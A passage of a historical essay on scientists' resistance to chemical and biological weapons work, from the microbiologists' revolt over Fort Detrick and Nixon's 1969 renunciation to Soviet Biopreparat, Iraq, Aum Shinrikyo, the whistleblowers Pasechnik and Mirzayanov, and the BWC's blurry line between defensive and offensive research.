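In January 1967 the journalist Elinor Langer described the society's links with Detrick in *Science*. The advisory committee had never been a secret, but many members were surprised to learn that it existed. Alvin Clark, a Berkeley scientist and president of the Northern California branch, invited Housewright to join a discussion that would include the morality of germ warfare. Housewright had already told a colleague that he saw no point in sending a "sacrificial goat", and he declined. The branch then formally asked the national society what the committee was for.

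At the society's annual meeting in New York that May, Issar Smith of the Albert Einstein College of Medicine and his allies circulated a petition condemning germ weapons research. They forced a vote on dissolving the committee and lost by roughly 300 to 30. Merrill Snyder, who strongly supported Detrick, recalled those figures a year later, but Vogel also describes the defeat as overwhelming.

At a special meeting in November, the Californians heard a retired general, J. H. Rothschild, argue that germ weapons were effective and more humane than bombs. Joshua Lederberg told them that biological warfare was suicidal for the human race. The members mostly avoided deciding who was right and instead asked whether a society devoted to open science should have a committee that required security clearances, and whether a society with foreign members should advise one country's army. They voted to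 ask the national society to end the committee, but acknowledged that Detrick's research might be useful for public health.

James Moulder, the committee's new chairman, attended the meeting and came to agree with this view. Later that month he persuaded the committee to vote unanimously to disband, but its members had different reasons. Moulder thought that the society shouldn't have a standing committee for any government agency. Others were happy to help Detrick but felt that two days of meetings a year achieved nothing, particularly after an army reorganisation had ended their direct access to the general in charge. Salvador Luria, a molecular biologist who was about to become the society's president, welcomed the vote because he opposed germ weapons altogether.

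Protesters also targeted a scientific symposium that Housewright planned for Detrick's 25th anniversary in 1968, with the American Institute of Biological Sciences as co-sponsor. Researchers in New York organised a boycott, and 16 of the 20 invited speakers withdrew. The organisers found substitutes and held the symposium anyway. But some of the substitutes were old friends of Detrick, including a member of the advisory committee, so their presence couldn't show that the wider profession respected the laboratory, and the withdrawals showed that it didn't. *Science* reported the dispute.

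In May 1968 the society's executive council dissolved the committee, accepting its recommendation. Luria announced the decision in his presidential address and praised it as an ethical stand against secret military research. The audience was too shocked to applaud. The next day Snyder protested that he had been assured the decision "had nothing to do with moral issues". Another speaker, who had worked at Detrick, said many of those present owed some of their success to the laboratory. The meeting voted 172 to 58 to recommend bringing the committee back.

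Luria retreated, telling the society's council that he had expressed only a personal view, and his side now based its argument on what was good for the society. That summer council members voted by post to confirm the committee's dissolution rather than reinstate it, and in October the society notified Housewright.

### Leaving ethics out

Members could support ending the committee because it was secret, because it was useless or because germ weapons were wrong. As long as they didn't have to agree on a reason, those who admired Detrick could vote with those who wanted it closed. Luria's speech broke up that alliance by calling the decision ethical, which made a vote for it look like a vote against Detrick and the colleagues who had worked there. Robert Hungate, a microbiologist at the University of California, Davis, thought that much of the opposition came from people who read it that way.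 He thought the society had no business approving or disapproving of Detrick.

But the two votes differed in more than the argument Luria used. The summer ballot went to the wider council, and one of his allies had said that the people at the May meeting might not be representative. Both sides also lobbied in the weeks between the votes. It is therefore impossible to say how many people changed their minds because Luria stopped talking about ethics.

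The victory also had a limited effect because the society withdrew its endorsement of Detrick without saying that making germ weapons was wrong. Scientists who worked there therefore suffered little official stigma. Detrick still had nearly 1,500 employees when Nixon made his announcement.

Some younger scientists weren't satisfied with this. At the society's 1969 meeting, David Baltimore and Alice Huang, both of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, helped organise a protest against germ weapons research itself. The protesters estimated that more than 400 people came to hear Meselson speak and that 60 joined their movement. Baltimore later recalled that the society's leaders took the protest as an attack on fellow members, "which it was". But the leaders dealt with the protesters tactfully, and Huang became president of the society in 1988.

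### Nixon's review

By 1969 the controversy had spread well beyond the universities. The year before, a nerve gas test at the army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah had caused a major accident, and Congress was asking how the army stored, moved and tested its chemical weapons. According to Wright in *Preventing a Biological Arms Race*, the Senate Armed Services Committee voted to remove all $16 million for offensive research on chemical and biological weapons from that year's defence bill. Amendments to the bill in August prohibited open-air tests of lethal agents and the purchase of systems for delivering them.

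The administration had already begun to reconsider its policy. Declassified papers summarised in Wampler (2001), in *The September 11th Sourcebooks*, show how the decision developed:

- On 30 April 1969 the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, urged Henry Kissinger, now Nixon's national security adviser, to have the policy studied immediately, because he expected criticism to grow.
- On 28 May Kissinger ordered a review by the defence and state departments, the CIA and other agencies.
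- That summer a panel of the president's scientific advisers recommended giving up all offensive germ weapons and destroying the stocks.
- On 22 October Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, endorsed the panel's advice. He wanted wide publicity for any renunciation, to overcome what he called a "large reservoir of skepticism, cynicism, and incredulity".
- By 17 November Laird favoured keeping only research for defence and to guard against technological surprise, and State Department officials advised their own secretary to support him.

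Nixon announced the decision on 25 November. He said that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". The United States would destroy its stocks, limit itself to defensive research and support a British draft of the treaty that became the BWC. In February 1970 he extended the ban to toxins.

### Why did he do it?

Neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentioned the decision in his memoirs, and Wright concluded that the precise reasons "remain obscure".

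Protest is the best explanation for the timing. Laird asked for the review because he expected criticism. Vogel writes that officials came to see germ weapons research as a political embarrassment that brought little military gain, citing Tucker's *A Farewell to Germs* (2002) and a later article by David Goldman on the army's leadership. Nixon also wanted credit for ending the programme. The day after the announcement, he had Kissinger brief the White House staff, partly to make the point that Johnson could not have done the same.

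But protest doesn't explain very well which weapons Nixon gave up. The scientists who petitioned Johnson had asked him above all to stop using chemicals in Vietnam, and Nixon kept both herbicides and tear gas. Wright suggests that the decision was partly a compromise, in which Nixon gave up the weapons with the least military use to appease his critics and kept the ones his forces were using.

This compromise was possible because officials doubted that germ weapons were worth having. Meselson had encouraged those doubts by giving Kissinger, a former Harvard colleague, studies of the weapons' high risks and limited usefulness. But secret American field trials had shown that the weapons could kill on a huge scale, according to *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a book on the programme. The reviewer thinks Nixon's renunciation was meant to mislead poorer countries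 into thinking germ weapons weren't worth the effort. A country that couldn't afford nuclear weapons might otherwise have built germ weapons to counter American ones.

Wright thinks this fear of cheap weapons spreading may have been decisive. Han Swyter, a former Defense Department adviser, told a National Academy of Sciences symposium in October 1969 that the spread of chemical and biological weapons would reduce American power. The United States and the Soviet Union would both lose some of the advantage they got from expensive nuclear and conventional forces. This argument doesn't appeal to conscience, but Meselson had also warned about cheap weapons in 1966. He may have influenced officials, or they may have reached the same conclusion themselves. The argument can't explain why the United States acted in 1969, because another commentator had made it in 1964, when the programme was in no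 danger.

In the summer of 1969 Britain proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone, which made Nixon's decision to renounce them easier to present. The Soviet bloc wanted to ban chemical weapons as well, but by supporting the British draft Nixon could join an international disarmament effort without giving up chemical weapons. The Soviet Union accepted a separate biological treaty in 1971. Wright thinks Nixon's renunciation may have helped to change the Soviet position, which would make the treaty at least partly a result of his decision.

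Protest therefore probably forced the review, while the weak military case and the fear of cheap weapons made giving up germ weapons attractive. If the armed forces had valued them as highly as herbicides, Nixon would probably have kept them too. The microbiologists' revolt was only a small part of the protest. Detrick lost an advisory committee and some respectability, but the laboratory could have carried on without either. Scientists who advised the government had more direct influence. The best known of them, Meselson, didn't belong to the society, and Housewright was still complaining in the early 1980s that he was "not a microbiologist".

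### After the renunciation

In February 1970 the society's council passed with little argument a resolution praising Nixon's decision. The society then began lobbying for the staff who were losing their jobs, many of whom were members. In 1972 much of Detrick became a cancer research centre.

The CIA, which had worked with Detrick since 1952, disobeyed the president and secretly kept a small collection of germs and toxins that included smallpox and 100 grams of anthrax. Wampler writes that this was enough to sicken or kill millions of people. The public learned of the collection in 1975, when a Senate committee was investigating the agency.

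## Why did scientists in the Soviet Union and elsewhere build banned weapons?

Around the time Nixon gave up American germ weapons, a leading Soviet biologist was urging his government to develop better ones. The Soviet Union signed the BWC in 1972, then secretly expanded its programme. By the late 1980s more than 60,000 people worked on it, according to *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999). Ken Alibek had been second-in-command of Biopreparat, the part of the programme that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical agency.

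The official papers are still secret, so most of the evidence comes from scientists who took part, and they have reason to make themselves look reluctant. Even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to know about top-level decisions, as Zilinskas (2016) points out in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*.

### Weapons money for genetics

Stalin and his successor, Nikita Khrushchev, backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, and stopped other biologists from teaching it. A few directors of physics and chemistry institutes defied them by hiring geneticists under false pretences. Lysenko lost his political protection in 1964, but most Soviet microbiologists still didn't understand molecular biology in the early 1970s, when Western scientists were learning to move genes between organisms.

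Yuri Ovchinnikov, a protein chemist, wanted to catch up. He had joined the Communist Party at 28 and became a full member of the Academy of Sciences in 1970, in his mid-thirties. He was soon one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the party's ruling committee. In 1970 or early 1971 he reportedly sent the party leadership a memorandum on using the new techniques to develop biological weapons, modelled on a physicist's 1938 proposal to Stalin for an atomic bomb. He is supposed to have said that the party would never pay for ten medicines, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though Zilinskas isn't sure the quotation is genuine.

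Many generals preferred explosive weapons. Ovchinnikov probably told them that the United States was likely to use genetic engineering to create new germs for war. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the army's germ weapons programme and had to defend it against sceptical colleagues, came to support Ovchinnikov. Alibek writes that Ovchinnikov also gave the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, private lectures on genetics. In 1971 a secret order made biotechnology a priority for the armed forces, and a second order in 1974 promoted it in medicine, farming and industry.

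Several former weapons scientists said that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in germ weapons and used them to gain political power and money for scientists he favoured. Their account calls for some caution. The story of the memorandum comes from Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat director who heard about it from friends and never read it. Ovchinnikov died in the 1980s, before any of these men told their stories in the West, so he was convenient to blame. But an admirer, a later director of his old institute, gave much the same account, praising him for convincing the country's leaders to start the work, which the director called "biosecurity". Ovchinnikov also had help. Milton Leitenberg, who wrote a history of the programme with Zilinskas, told the U.S. House of Representatives in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014) that a small group of senior Academy scientists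 was instrumental in keeping it going.

The replaceability argument assumes that a government already wants a weapon and is looking for people to build it. In this case, a scientist, Ovchinnikov, helped make the government want it. If he had kept quiet, the army would still have had its older germ weapons, but Smirnov would have lacked his most persuasive ally.

### What the recruits heard

Biopreparat, founded in 1973, recruited through the academies, the health ministry and the plague-control institutes. Christopher Davis, a former British intelligence officer, estimated that civilian work never made up much more than 15 per cent of the activity at any of its 52 sites (Davis (1999), in *Nuclear blindness*).

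Alibek met his recruiter, a polite man in civilian clothes, in April 1975 at his medical school in Tomsk, Siberia. The man told him that the job had "something to do with biological defense" and that he mustn't mention it even to his parents. The interview took less than ten minutes. Alibek, who was 25, suspected that he wasn't hearing the whole truth but was too flattered to care. His letter of assignment gave only a post office box as an address. Some of his classmates guessed that he was going to a germ laboratory.

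At a complex in Omutninsk, in western Russia, that officially made pesticides, a KGB officer told Alibek that a treaty banned biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had signed it. The officer said the Americans had signed it too but were lying. Alibek replied that he believed this. The conversation lasted five minutes, and he writes that no official ever raised a question of ethics with him again. Leitenberg and Zilinskas found that the other weapons scientists they interviewed had all attended KGB briefings about secret American research. Some thought the briefings were a crude appeal to patriotism.

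The United States had helped make the KGB's claim believable by running a deception campaign in the late 1960s that falsely implied it had a hidden germ weapons programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas called this "a horrendous mistake", according to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

Alibek first saw the American laboratories in December 1991, when he toured four sites with a Soviet delegation. At Fort Detrick a colonel tasted a suspicious pile of grey powder, which turned out to be salt for icy roads. Another officer climbed a water tower in Arkansas to check that it was one. Detrick had two anthrax specialists, while the Soviet programme had 2,000. Alibek concluded that the Americans had stopped making germ weapons. But General Kalinin, the head of Biopreparat, helped to write a summary for the Kremlin claiming that the visit had proved the opposite. Alibek resigned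 soon afterwards.

The cover story did deceive the workers who ran the pesticide plant at Omutninsk, who had no idea why they were training young officers. But scientists like Alibek knew within months that they were learning to make weapons, and they knew that a treaty forbade it. For them, the KGB's story served more as an excuse for the work than as a way to hide its purpose.

### What would refusing have cost?

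Under Stalin, the security police arrested microbiologists to get their expertise cheaply and put them to work in prison laboratories. Some willingly stayed on in the same institutes after their release. The state no longer needed such methods in the 1970s, because it paid for all research and the party controlled researchers' careers. Party committees had to approve the appointment of laboratory heads and even of librarians at scientific institutes. A biologist who fell out with the authorities could lose any chance of a good post, and had no private company or independent university to turn to.

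Alibek tried to leave after about four months. A fellow trainee, Vladimir Rumyantsev, had become depressed and asked him how doctors could do such work. Alibek travelled five hours by train to post a letter to his father, hoping the KGB wouldn't open it. His father, a wounded war veteran, then asked the defence minister to transfer his son closer to home. The minister replied that the country couldn't spare him.

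Nobody seems to have punished Alibek for asking. He began to feel proud that he was needed, and he enjoyed the research. By 1988 he was Biopreparat's first deputy chief and earned as much as a government minister. Nobody else in his training group left either. None of them flatly refused to work, so we can't learn from his story what would have happened to someone who did. But it does suggest that promotion and interesting problems, as well as fear, kept people in the programme.

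Alibek is frank about his ambition, but he also presents himself as having a conscience at the beginning and end of his career. In between, he developed a more potent anthrax weapon, and from 1988 he directed efforts to hide the programme from foreign inspectors. He says he objected when a colleague proposed killing Pasechnik for defecting, but we have only his word for that. He later joined an American biotechnology company and warned that defences against germ weapons were dangerously inadequate, so he also had some interest in making the Soviet threat sound large.

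Igor Domaradskij, another senior scientist in the programme, described himself in *Biowarrior* as an "inconvenient man" who was often in conflict with officials (Domaradskij and Orent, 2003). That may well be true, but he kept working for them. He called Smirnov, a general, "our apologist for biological warfare". That seems fair, though it also makes Smirnov responsible for the ideas and leaves the scientists responsible only for the research.

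### Iraq and Aum Shinrikyo

Iraq's weapons scientists also worked in secret for a dictatorship, but many of them had first studied in the West. Rihab Taha went to Britain in 1979 and wrote a doctoral thesis on tobacco plant diseases at the University of East Anglia, according to Times Higher Education. She then became a leading figure in Iraq's germ weapons programme. John Turner, who had taught her for four years, told the Mail & Guardian (2003) that she was the last student he would have suspected. The Daily Bruin (2003) reported that Nissar al-Hindawi, the programme's former technical director, had an American doctorate in microbiology. It also cited an Iraqi defector's estimate that about half of the country's top 30 nuclear experts in 1990 had studied in the United States.

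These scientists had seen how their profession worked in freer countries, and some could perhaps have stayed there. Those who went home seem to have done the work for patriotic reasons. Wouter Basson of South Africa's Project Coast similarly said that he had acted as a soldier. Taha told the BBC, as quoted in the online encyclopedia Knowledge (XXG), that Iraq had "been threatened by different enemies" and had never wanted to harm anybody. But by Iraq's own account, it had 25 missiles with germ warheads ready by the end of 1990.

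Saddam Hussein also publicly gave her a prize for her work, as Deseret News reported in *Dr. Germ a threat to the planet*. Fear also mattered. In 2003 she kept silent about anthrax that Iraqi scientists had dumped near one of Saddam's palaces, according to Fox News (2015). Her silence added to the suspicion that Iraq still had germ weapons, shortly before the United States invaded.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo recruited its scientists in a democracy. On 20 March 1995 its members released sarin in the Tokyo underground, injuring more than 5,500 people and eventually killing thirteen (Zanders (2016), in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*). Seiichi Endo, who led the cult's work on germs, had been a graduate student in virology at Kyoto University. Masami Tsuchiya, who made its nerve agents, had a master's degree in organic chemistry. Neither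 needed the cult for a career, and no government had ordered them to build anything. They chose to join a religious movement whose leader predicted an apocalyptic war, though leaving it could be dangerous. In 1989 the cult had murdered a member who wanted to leave.

Danzig, Sageman and Leighton studied the weapons of the cult Aum Shinrikyo by interviewing members, some of them on death row (*Aum Shinrikyo*, 2011). Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, thought that growing bacteria required "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist could follow a recipe for a chemical weapon (CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). The cult's germ weapons failed, but it needed only a few willing graduates for its chemical attack, however many other chemists would have refused.

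### Pasechnik's defection

On 6 October 1989, American and Soviet scientists met in Moscow to discuss the control of biological weapons. Their national academies had arranged the talks, according to *Meeting of Working Groups of the US National Academy of Sciences*. They met at the Shemyakin Institute, which Ovchinnikov had once directed and which was part of the secret programme. The Soviet academy could hardly help expose a violation in which its own institutes were taking part.

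Later that month Vladimir Pasechnik travelled to France to look at laboratory equipment and asked for asylum at the British embassy in Paris. He ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad that had built a machine for grinding germs into fine powder and was working on ways to spray them from cruise missiles. He had been planning to defect since 1988 but had never been allowed to go abroad before, according to the online biography *Vladimir Pasechnik*.

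Pasechnik told British officials, "I couldn't sleep at night, thinking about what we were doing." Alibek remembered him worrying instead about whether he had accomplished what he wanted, since he was 51 and expected to have to retire at 55. Both accounts may be true, though Pasechnik had good reason to stress his conscience to the people giving him asylum.

Pasechnik gave Western governments their first inside account of Biopreparat, and they used it to press for access. In January 1991 a British and American team made the first foreign visit to its laboratories. Alibek writes that officials decided to destroy everything connected with weapons at Pasechnik's institute and make it genuinely civilian, which left a major gap in the programme. If Pasechnik had merely resigned, Biopreparat could have appointed another director and carried on.

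Pasechnik didn't end the programme on his own. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and President Boris Yeltsin banned offensive research in April 1992. Alibek defected later that year and confirmed what Pasechnik had said. Even so, Davis reports that Britain and the United States still believed in 1993 that the work was continuing, and by 1999 Western experts had not managed to visit the defence ministry's own laboratories.

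The government Pasechnik told kept his information secret. The Spectator (1993) was the first in the British press to publish his name, more than three years after he defected. In the meantime, diplomats could put pressure on Moscow, but other scientists couldn't condemn colleagues they hadn't heard about.

### Mirzayanov and Novichok

Vil Mirzayanov, who had worked for 26 years at a Moscow institute that developed chemical weapons, told the newspapers about its work. The weapons included a new family of nerve agents called Novichok. Outskirts Press' *Biography of Dr. Vil Mirzayanov*, published by the company that issued his book, says that he first complained inside the institute, without success. In 1991 he hinted at the programme in a short newspaper article. Few people noticed it apart from his employer and the KGB, and he lost his job.

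On 20 September 1992 Mirzayanov and another chemist, Lev Fyodorov, wrote in the weekly *Moscow News* that Russia had secretly tested an extremely powerful new chemical weapon. Security officers detained both men the next month. The Moscow Times reported in *Scientists Arrested For Article* that Fyodorov was released after a day. The officers held Mirzayanov for 11 days and then put him under house arrest. He had published no formulas or instructions for making the agents.

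No country had yet signed the CWC, so the government could argue it had broken no ban. General Anatoly Kuntsevich, Yeltsin's adviser on chemical disarmament, told a reporter that Russia had "played the game under the agreed-upon rules", according to the NZ Herald. Russia said it was doing defensive research and wasn't stockpiling Novichok.

Russia prosecuted Mirzayanov anyway. *Post Soviet Sakharovs* (2016) describes how the prime minister signed a secret decree in March 1993 that retroactively made his disclosures a crime. Joshua Lederberg, then president of the New York Academy of Sciences, urged Russia to drop the case, arguing that people would otherwise have to conclude that Mirzayanov was telling the truth. The trial opened behind closed doors in January 1994. Mirzayanov told the Los Angeles Times (1994) that its purpose was to intimidate other scientists.

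Prosecutors dropped the charges that March, after the American government protested (Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Arms Whistle-Blower Cleared* (1994)). The authorities then sued him for 30 million roubles, according to a 1995 Times Higher Education report.

Mirzayanov revealed to the world that Novichok existed, but his disclosure didn't get rid of it. Novichok poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal in England in 2018 and Alexei Navalny in 2020. Mirzayanov told SBS that he could never get over having been "involved in this dirty business", but added, "I just did my job" (*Novichok scientist's 'deep regret' over his role in development*).

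### What refusal needs

Scientists need four things to refuse effectively. They have to know what the work is for and be able to leave it. They need a profession independent of the state, which can offer them other work and defend them if they object. They also need someone to tell who can act. Soviet weapons scientists couldn't even turn to their own foreign ministry, which officially knew nothing about the programme. When Alibek told a ministry official that Omutninsk made pesticides, the official replied that he wasn't stupid and asked for the truth, but Alibek didn't tell him.

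| | Knew the purpose | Could leave | Independent profession | Someone to tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopreparat's recruits | Yes, but heard that it was defence | Alibek's request failed | No | Nobody they could safely reach |
| Iraq's scientists | Yes | Perhaps, while abroad | Only abroad | UN inspectors from 1991, at great risk |
| Aum's graduates | Yes, once they had the work | At first; later in danger | Yes, outside the cult | Police and newspapers |
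| Pasechnik | Yes | On one foreign trip | No | British officials |
| Mirzayanov | Yes | Yes, but lost his job | Support mainly from abroad | Newspapers |

Pasechnik and Mirzayanov had both known for years what they were building. They spoke out when the Soviet system was weakening, Pasechnik once he could travel and Mirzayanov once he could find an editor willing to print his story. Other scientists might have done the same given the same opportunities.

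But the opportunity to refuse wouldn't have changed much for Aum's graduates, who could have gone to the police, or for Ovchinnikov, who had proposed the work himself, because they didn't want to refuse. Colleagues can sometimes make scientists want to refuse by treating such work as shameful, but Ovchinnikov's didn't, and his old institute now bears his name.

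## If defensive research is allowed, what does a pledge refuse?

The recruiter who told Ken Alibek that his job involved biological defence was lying, but a recruiter in a country that complies with the BWC could be telling the truth. Biodefence is research meant to protect people against germ weapons. It includes work on vaccines and detectors, and threat assessment, which means finding out what an enemy's weapons could do. The treaty permits all this, so a scientist who wants to refuse weapons work has to decide where defence stops, and may not be able to tell from the experiment itself.

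### The purpose test

The first paragraph of Article I of the BWC bans germs and toxins whose types and quantities "have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A laboratory may keep a little anthrax to test a vaccine, but it would struggle to justify a tonne. The second paragraph bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use germs or toxins "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict".

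Neither paragraph mentions research. A British draft of July 1969 would have banned research aimed at producing germ weapons, and Britain also wanted to let international investigators look into doubtful projects. According to Leitenberg's *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research*, American and Soviet diplomats left research out of the final text. Kissinger's memorandum putting Nixon's 1969 decision into effect had already allowed Americans to study the offensive uses of germs where necessary to plan defences. Wright points out that this meant judging research by its motive, not by what it produced.

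In 1997, for example, Russian scientists reported that they had put genes from a related bacterium into anthrax. The new strain killed hamsters that had received Russia's standard vaccine. Someone planning an attack would want such a strain in order to get past the enemy's vaccine. Someone responsible for a vaccine might want it too, to find out whether the vaccine still worked. They would follow the same steps and write down the same results, but only the first would clearly be breaking the treaty. (AI researchers who test models for dangerous abilities have much the same problem.)

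Even experts who know the details can disagree about a project's purpose. Scientists at Vector, a Soviet virus institute, put genes from a horse virus that also infects people into vaccinia, the virus used in smallpox vaccine. Alibek said this was practice for doing the same with smallpox. Vector's officials said they were trying to make a better vaccine against the horse virus. Leitenberg found that American army scientists had used vaccinia in much the same way to develop vaccines. One of them had discussed his work in Siberia with an audience that included people from Vector. Leitenberg concluded that nobody could settle the dispute from the two accounts alone.

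Leitenberg had first looked for a way to tell offensive research from defensive research in 1970. He thought this was perhaps possible, but that people's answers depended largely on what they knew or suspected about the country's whole programme. He admitted that this was circular. An outsider has to know what the programme is for to judge an experiment, but the experiments are much of the evidence about the programme.

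### The Dugway laboratory

*Military Spending Spurs Interest In Research on Biological Weapons* (Shulman, 1986) reports that the Pentagon's yearly spending on biological weapons research rose under President Reagan from $14.9 million to a planned $73.2 million in 1987. Officials argued that the Soviet Union was breaking the BWC and that genetic engineering had made germ weapons more dangerous. Many critics thought the accusation was an excuse for spending more. The officials turned out to be right about the Soviet programme, though some of their evidence was poor.

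In 1984 the army asked Congress for money to build a laboratory at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, where it would test protective equipment against deadly germs and toxins in the air. The Committee for Responsible Genetics (1985), a Boston group whose board included many biologists, objected that harmless substitutes would work as well and that the laboratory would probably provoke similar Soviet research. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, replied that the army had to test its equipment against "known or suspected Soviet agents". Each side was partly right, because a harmless bacterium can show whether a mask keeps particles out but not whether a detector recognises plague.

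The Foundation on Economic Trends, a campaign group founded by Jeremy Rifkin, sued the army. In 1985 a federal judge blocked construction of the laboratory because the army's environmental statement was "clearly inadequate", the Los Angeles Times reported in *Judge Blocks Army Plan to Construct Chemical Testing Laboratory in Utah*. To settle a second lawsuit, the Pentagon agreed in February 1987 to assess the environmental effects of its whole biological programme. In September 1988, after intense local opposition, the army announced that the laboratory would have less stringent containment than planned, according to Stars and Stripes' *Army Scales Back Germ Warfare Lab Because of Public Opposition in Utah* (1988).

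These victories did not settle whether the research was defensive or offensive. The lawsuits relied on environmental law, and the Senate debate was mainly about whether germs might escape, but a laboratory that is safe for its neighbours can still develop weapons.

The opponents also failed to stop this kind of testing. Around 1992 the army began using two converted chambers at Edgewood Arsenal in Maryland to study how to spread dangerous germs through the air, starting with harmless substitutes. At Dugway it upgraded an old laboratory to handle more dangerous germs, which led to another lawsuit (Deseret News, *Suit against Dugway revives memories of '84*). By 2016 Dugway had a chamber for testing whole detection systems with live agents (Robinson 2016, *Life Sciences tour lays foundation for future endeavors*).

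### What the signers promised

In November 1987 the Committee for Responsible Genetics, later renamed the Council for Responsible Genetics, started a pledge for biologists and chemists. Signers promised "not to engage knowingly in research and teaching that will further the development" of agents for chemical and biological warfare. More than 200 had signed by early 1988, and about 500 by July. In October 1989 the Nobel laureate Christian Anfinsen, who was recruiting sponsors for the pledge, put the American total at more than 800. The Pentagon did not seem worried about finding other researchers, according to the Los Angeles Times editorial *The High Cost of Whiz Kids*.

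The word "knowingly" made signers answerable only for consequences they knew about. Without it, almost any microbiologist could break the pledge by accident, since somebody might one day use a study of how bacteria cause disease to design a weapon. But Jonathan King, who helped to start the pledge, wrote in Science for the People that hardly anyone would consciously work on developing biological weapons. If so, the signers had mostly promised to refuse something that nobody was going to ask of them openly. A scientist who believed the army's assurances could sign and keep an army contract.

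The pledge can also be read more strictly than the treaty, because the treaty covers the purpose of the work, while the signers made a promise about what their work would lead to. A researcher who makes vaccine-resistant anthrax for a defence laboratory may have a lawful purpose and still know that the results would help an attacker. On this reading, a signer should refuse that experiment even though the treaty might allow it. The pledge's wording supports either interpretation, and it had no body to rule on hard cases.

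The signers also did not promise to refuse military money, although Seth Shulman wrote in Science for the People that they had vowed to. The physicists who boycotted Star Wars had pledged to refuse funds from a particular source, so colleagues could check whether they kept their word. Such a promise would have cost biologists money. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, King's department voted against seeking Navy money for a biotechnology teaching programme. At a second meeting, the chairman told the staff that refusing would affect the department's budget, and they voted to apply. King thought the warning had been important in changing the result.

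The organisers planned to present the signatures at the BWC's 1991 review conference, together with a call for stronger checks on governments. They didn't expect the pledge to replace verification. The committee also campaigned for a law extending the treaty's ban to private citizens and companies, and the United States adopted one in 1990.

### The army and its critics

The biologist George Wald, another Nobel laureate, argued that in germ warfare "defense and offense go hand in hand" (Wald, in *Are We Gearing up for Biological Warfare?*). He reasoned that no country would dare to release a disease without first immunising its own people, so a new vaccine could be the first step towards an attack.

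Wald was right that some attackers need a vaccine, but every country that fears an attack needs one too, so having one is weak evidence that a country plans to attack. Attackers also don't always need one. Anthrax rarely spreads from person to person, so a government that used it on a distant city would have little reason to immunise its own population.

Colonel David Huxsoll, who commanded the army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, told the Senate in 1989 that vaccine and weapons research used very similar techniques at the basic stage but then diverged. A vaccine maker tries to weaken or kill the germ, while a weapon maker tries to make it more virulent, grow it in enormous quantities, keep it stable and find ways to spread it. Huxsoll said the treaty clearly prohibited the weapon maker's tasks.

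The U.S. Army's *Final Programmatic Environmental Impact Statement* (1989) stated just as firmly that the programme developed no weapons, "even defensive ones", and did not try to create new disease-causing organisms. The army considered ending its aerosol tests, pausing work on genetically engineered microbes and handing the programme to a civilian agency, but judged none of these a reasonable alternative.

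The journalist Charles Piller and the molecular biologist Keith Yamamoto examined 329 of the Pentagon's biotechnology projects from 1980 to 1986. They picked out 86 that seemed most clearly to have offensive uses, including 23 that could help defeat a vaccine. Leitenberg repeatedly asked them how they had chosen the projects but didn't get a detailed answer. Their count shows how much of the research a suspicious reader could find alarming, but not how much of it was meant to be offensive.

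Huxsoll's distinction is the most useful of these because a scientist in the laboratory can tell whether an experiment is meant to make a germ weaker or stronger. But it works only if defenders never need to make a germ stronger, and within a few years other American agencies had decided that defenders sometimes do.

### Secret projects and new money

On 4 September 2001 the New York Times revealed three secret American projects:

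- In Clear Vision, a contractor for the CIA built and tested a copy of a Soviet bomblet for scattering germs, using harmless substitutes.
- In Bacchus, a Pentagon agency built a small germ factory from commercially available equipment to see whether anyone would notice. It made two pounds of harmless bacteria similar to anthrax.
- In Jefferson, the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to reproduce the Russian vaccine-resistant anthrax, making a gram or less.

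Enemark, in *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent*, compared each project with the wording of Article I. Jefferson was the only project that involved real anthrax, but Enemark thought it came closest to being lawful, because the article's first paragraph allows germs for protective purposes. He thought Clear Vision was the most likely to have broken the treaty, because the second paragraph is about what a device is designed to do, whatever its owner intends. Someone may stir paint with a rifle, he wrote, but it is still designed to fire bullets. James Leonard, who had led the American negotiators of the BWC, agreed that the treaty was never meant to permit such devices for defence. The US government had approved Clear Vision over the objections of a State Department legal adviser.

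If Enemark and Leonard are right, a scientist can refuse to build a germ bomb without having to ask what it is for. The anthrax strain is a harder case. According to Leitenberg, Huxsoll's old institute had already declined to repeat the Soviet work because doing so might breach the treaty. The Defense Intelligence Agency took on the work instead.

Weeks after the revelations, letters containing anthrax killed five Americans. Federal biodefence spending rose from $414 million in 2001 to $7.6 billion in 2005, by Enemark's figures. He considered most of this work plainly benign but worried about a new threat assessment centre at Fort Detrick. In 2004 its deputy director summed up its tasks as "Acquire, Grow, Modify, Store, Stabilize, Package, Disperse". Several of these were on Huxsoll's list of things only a weapon maker would do.

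Defensive researchers can point to the Russian strain as an existing threat, but they have a weaker case for creating a germ that no enemy is known to have. Jonathan Tucker, a weapons specialist whom Enemark cites, warned that they would tend to assume an enemy thinks as they do. They could then spend years defending against their own inventions, while other countries copied the work to protect themselves.

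In 2005 more than 700 American microbiologists signed an open letter to the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of medical research. They complained that biodefence was drawing money away from basic microbiology and from diseases that made far more people ill. The NIH replied that the biodefence money would not otherwise have gone to microbiology. The signers wanted different priorities, but they did not promise to refuse biodefence grants. By then, refusing would have meant giving up one of the largest sources of money in their field.

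The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters came from Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the army's institute at Fort Detrick. He killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. In 2011 a National Academy of Sciences panel found that the science alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker was a biodefence scientist whose official work was lawful. Neither the purpose test nor a pledge offers much protection against a person like that.

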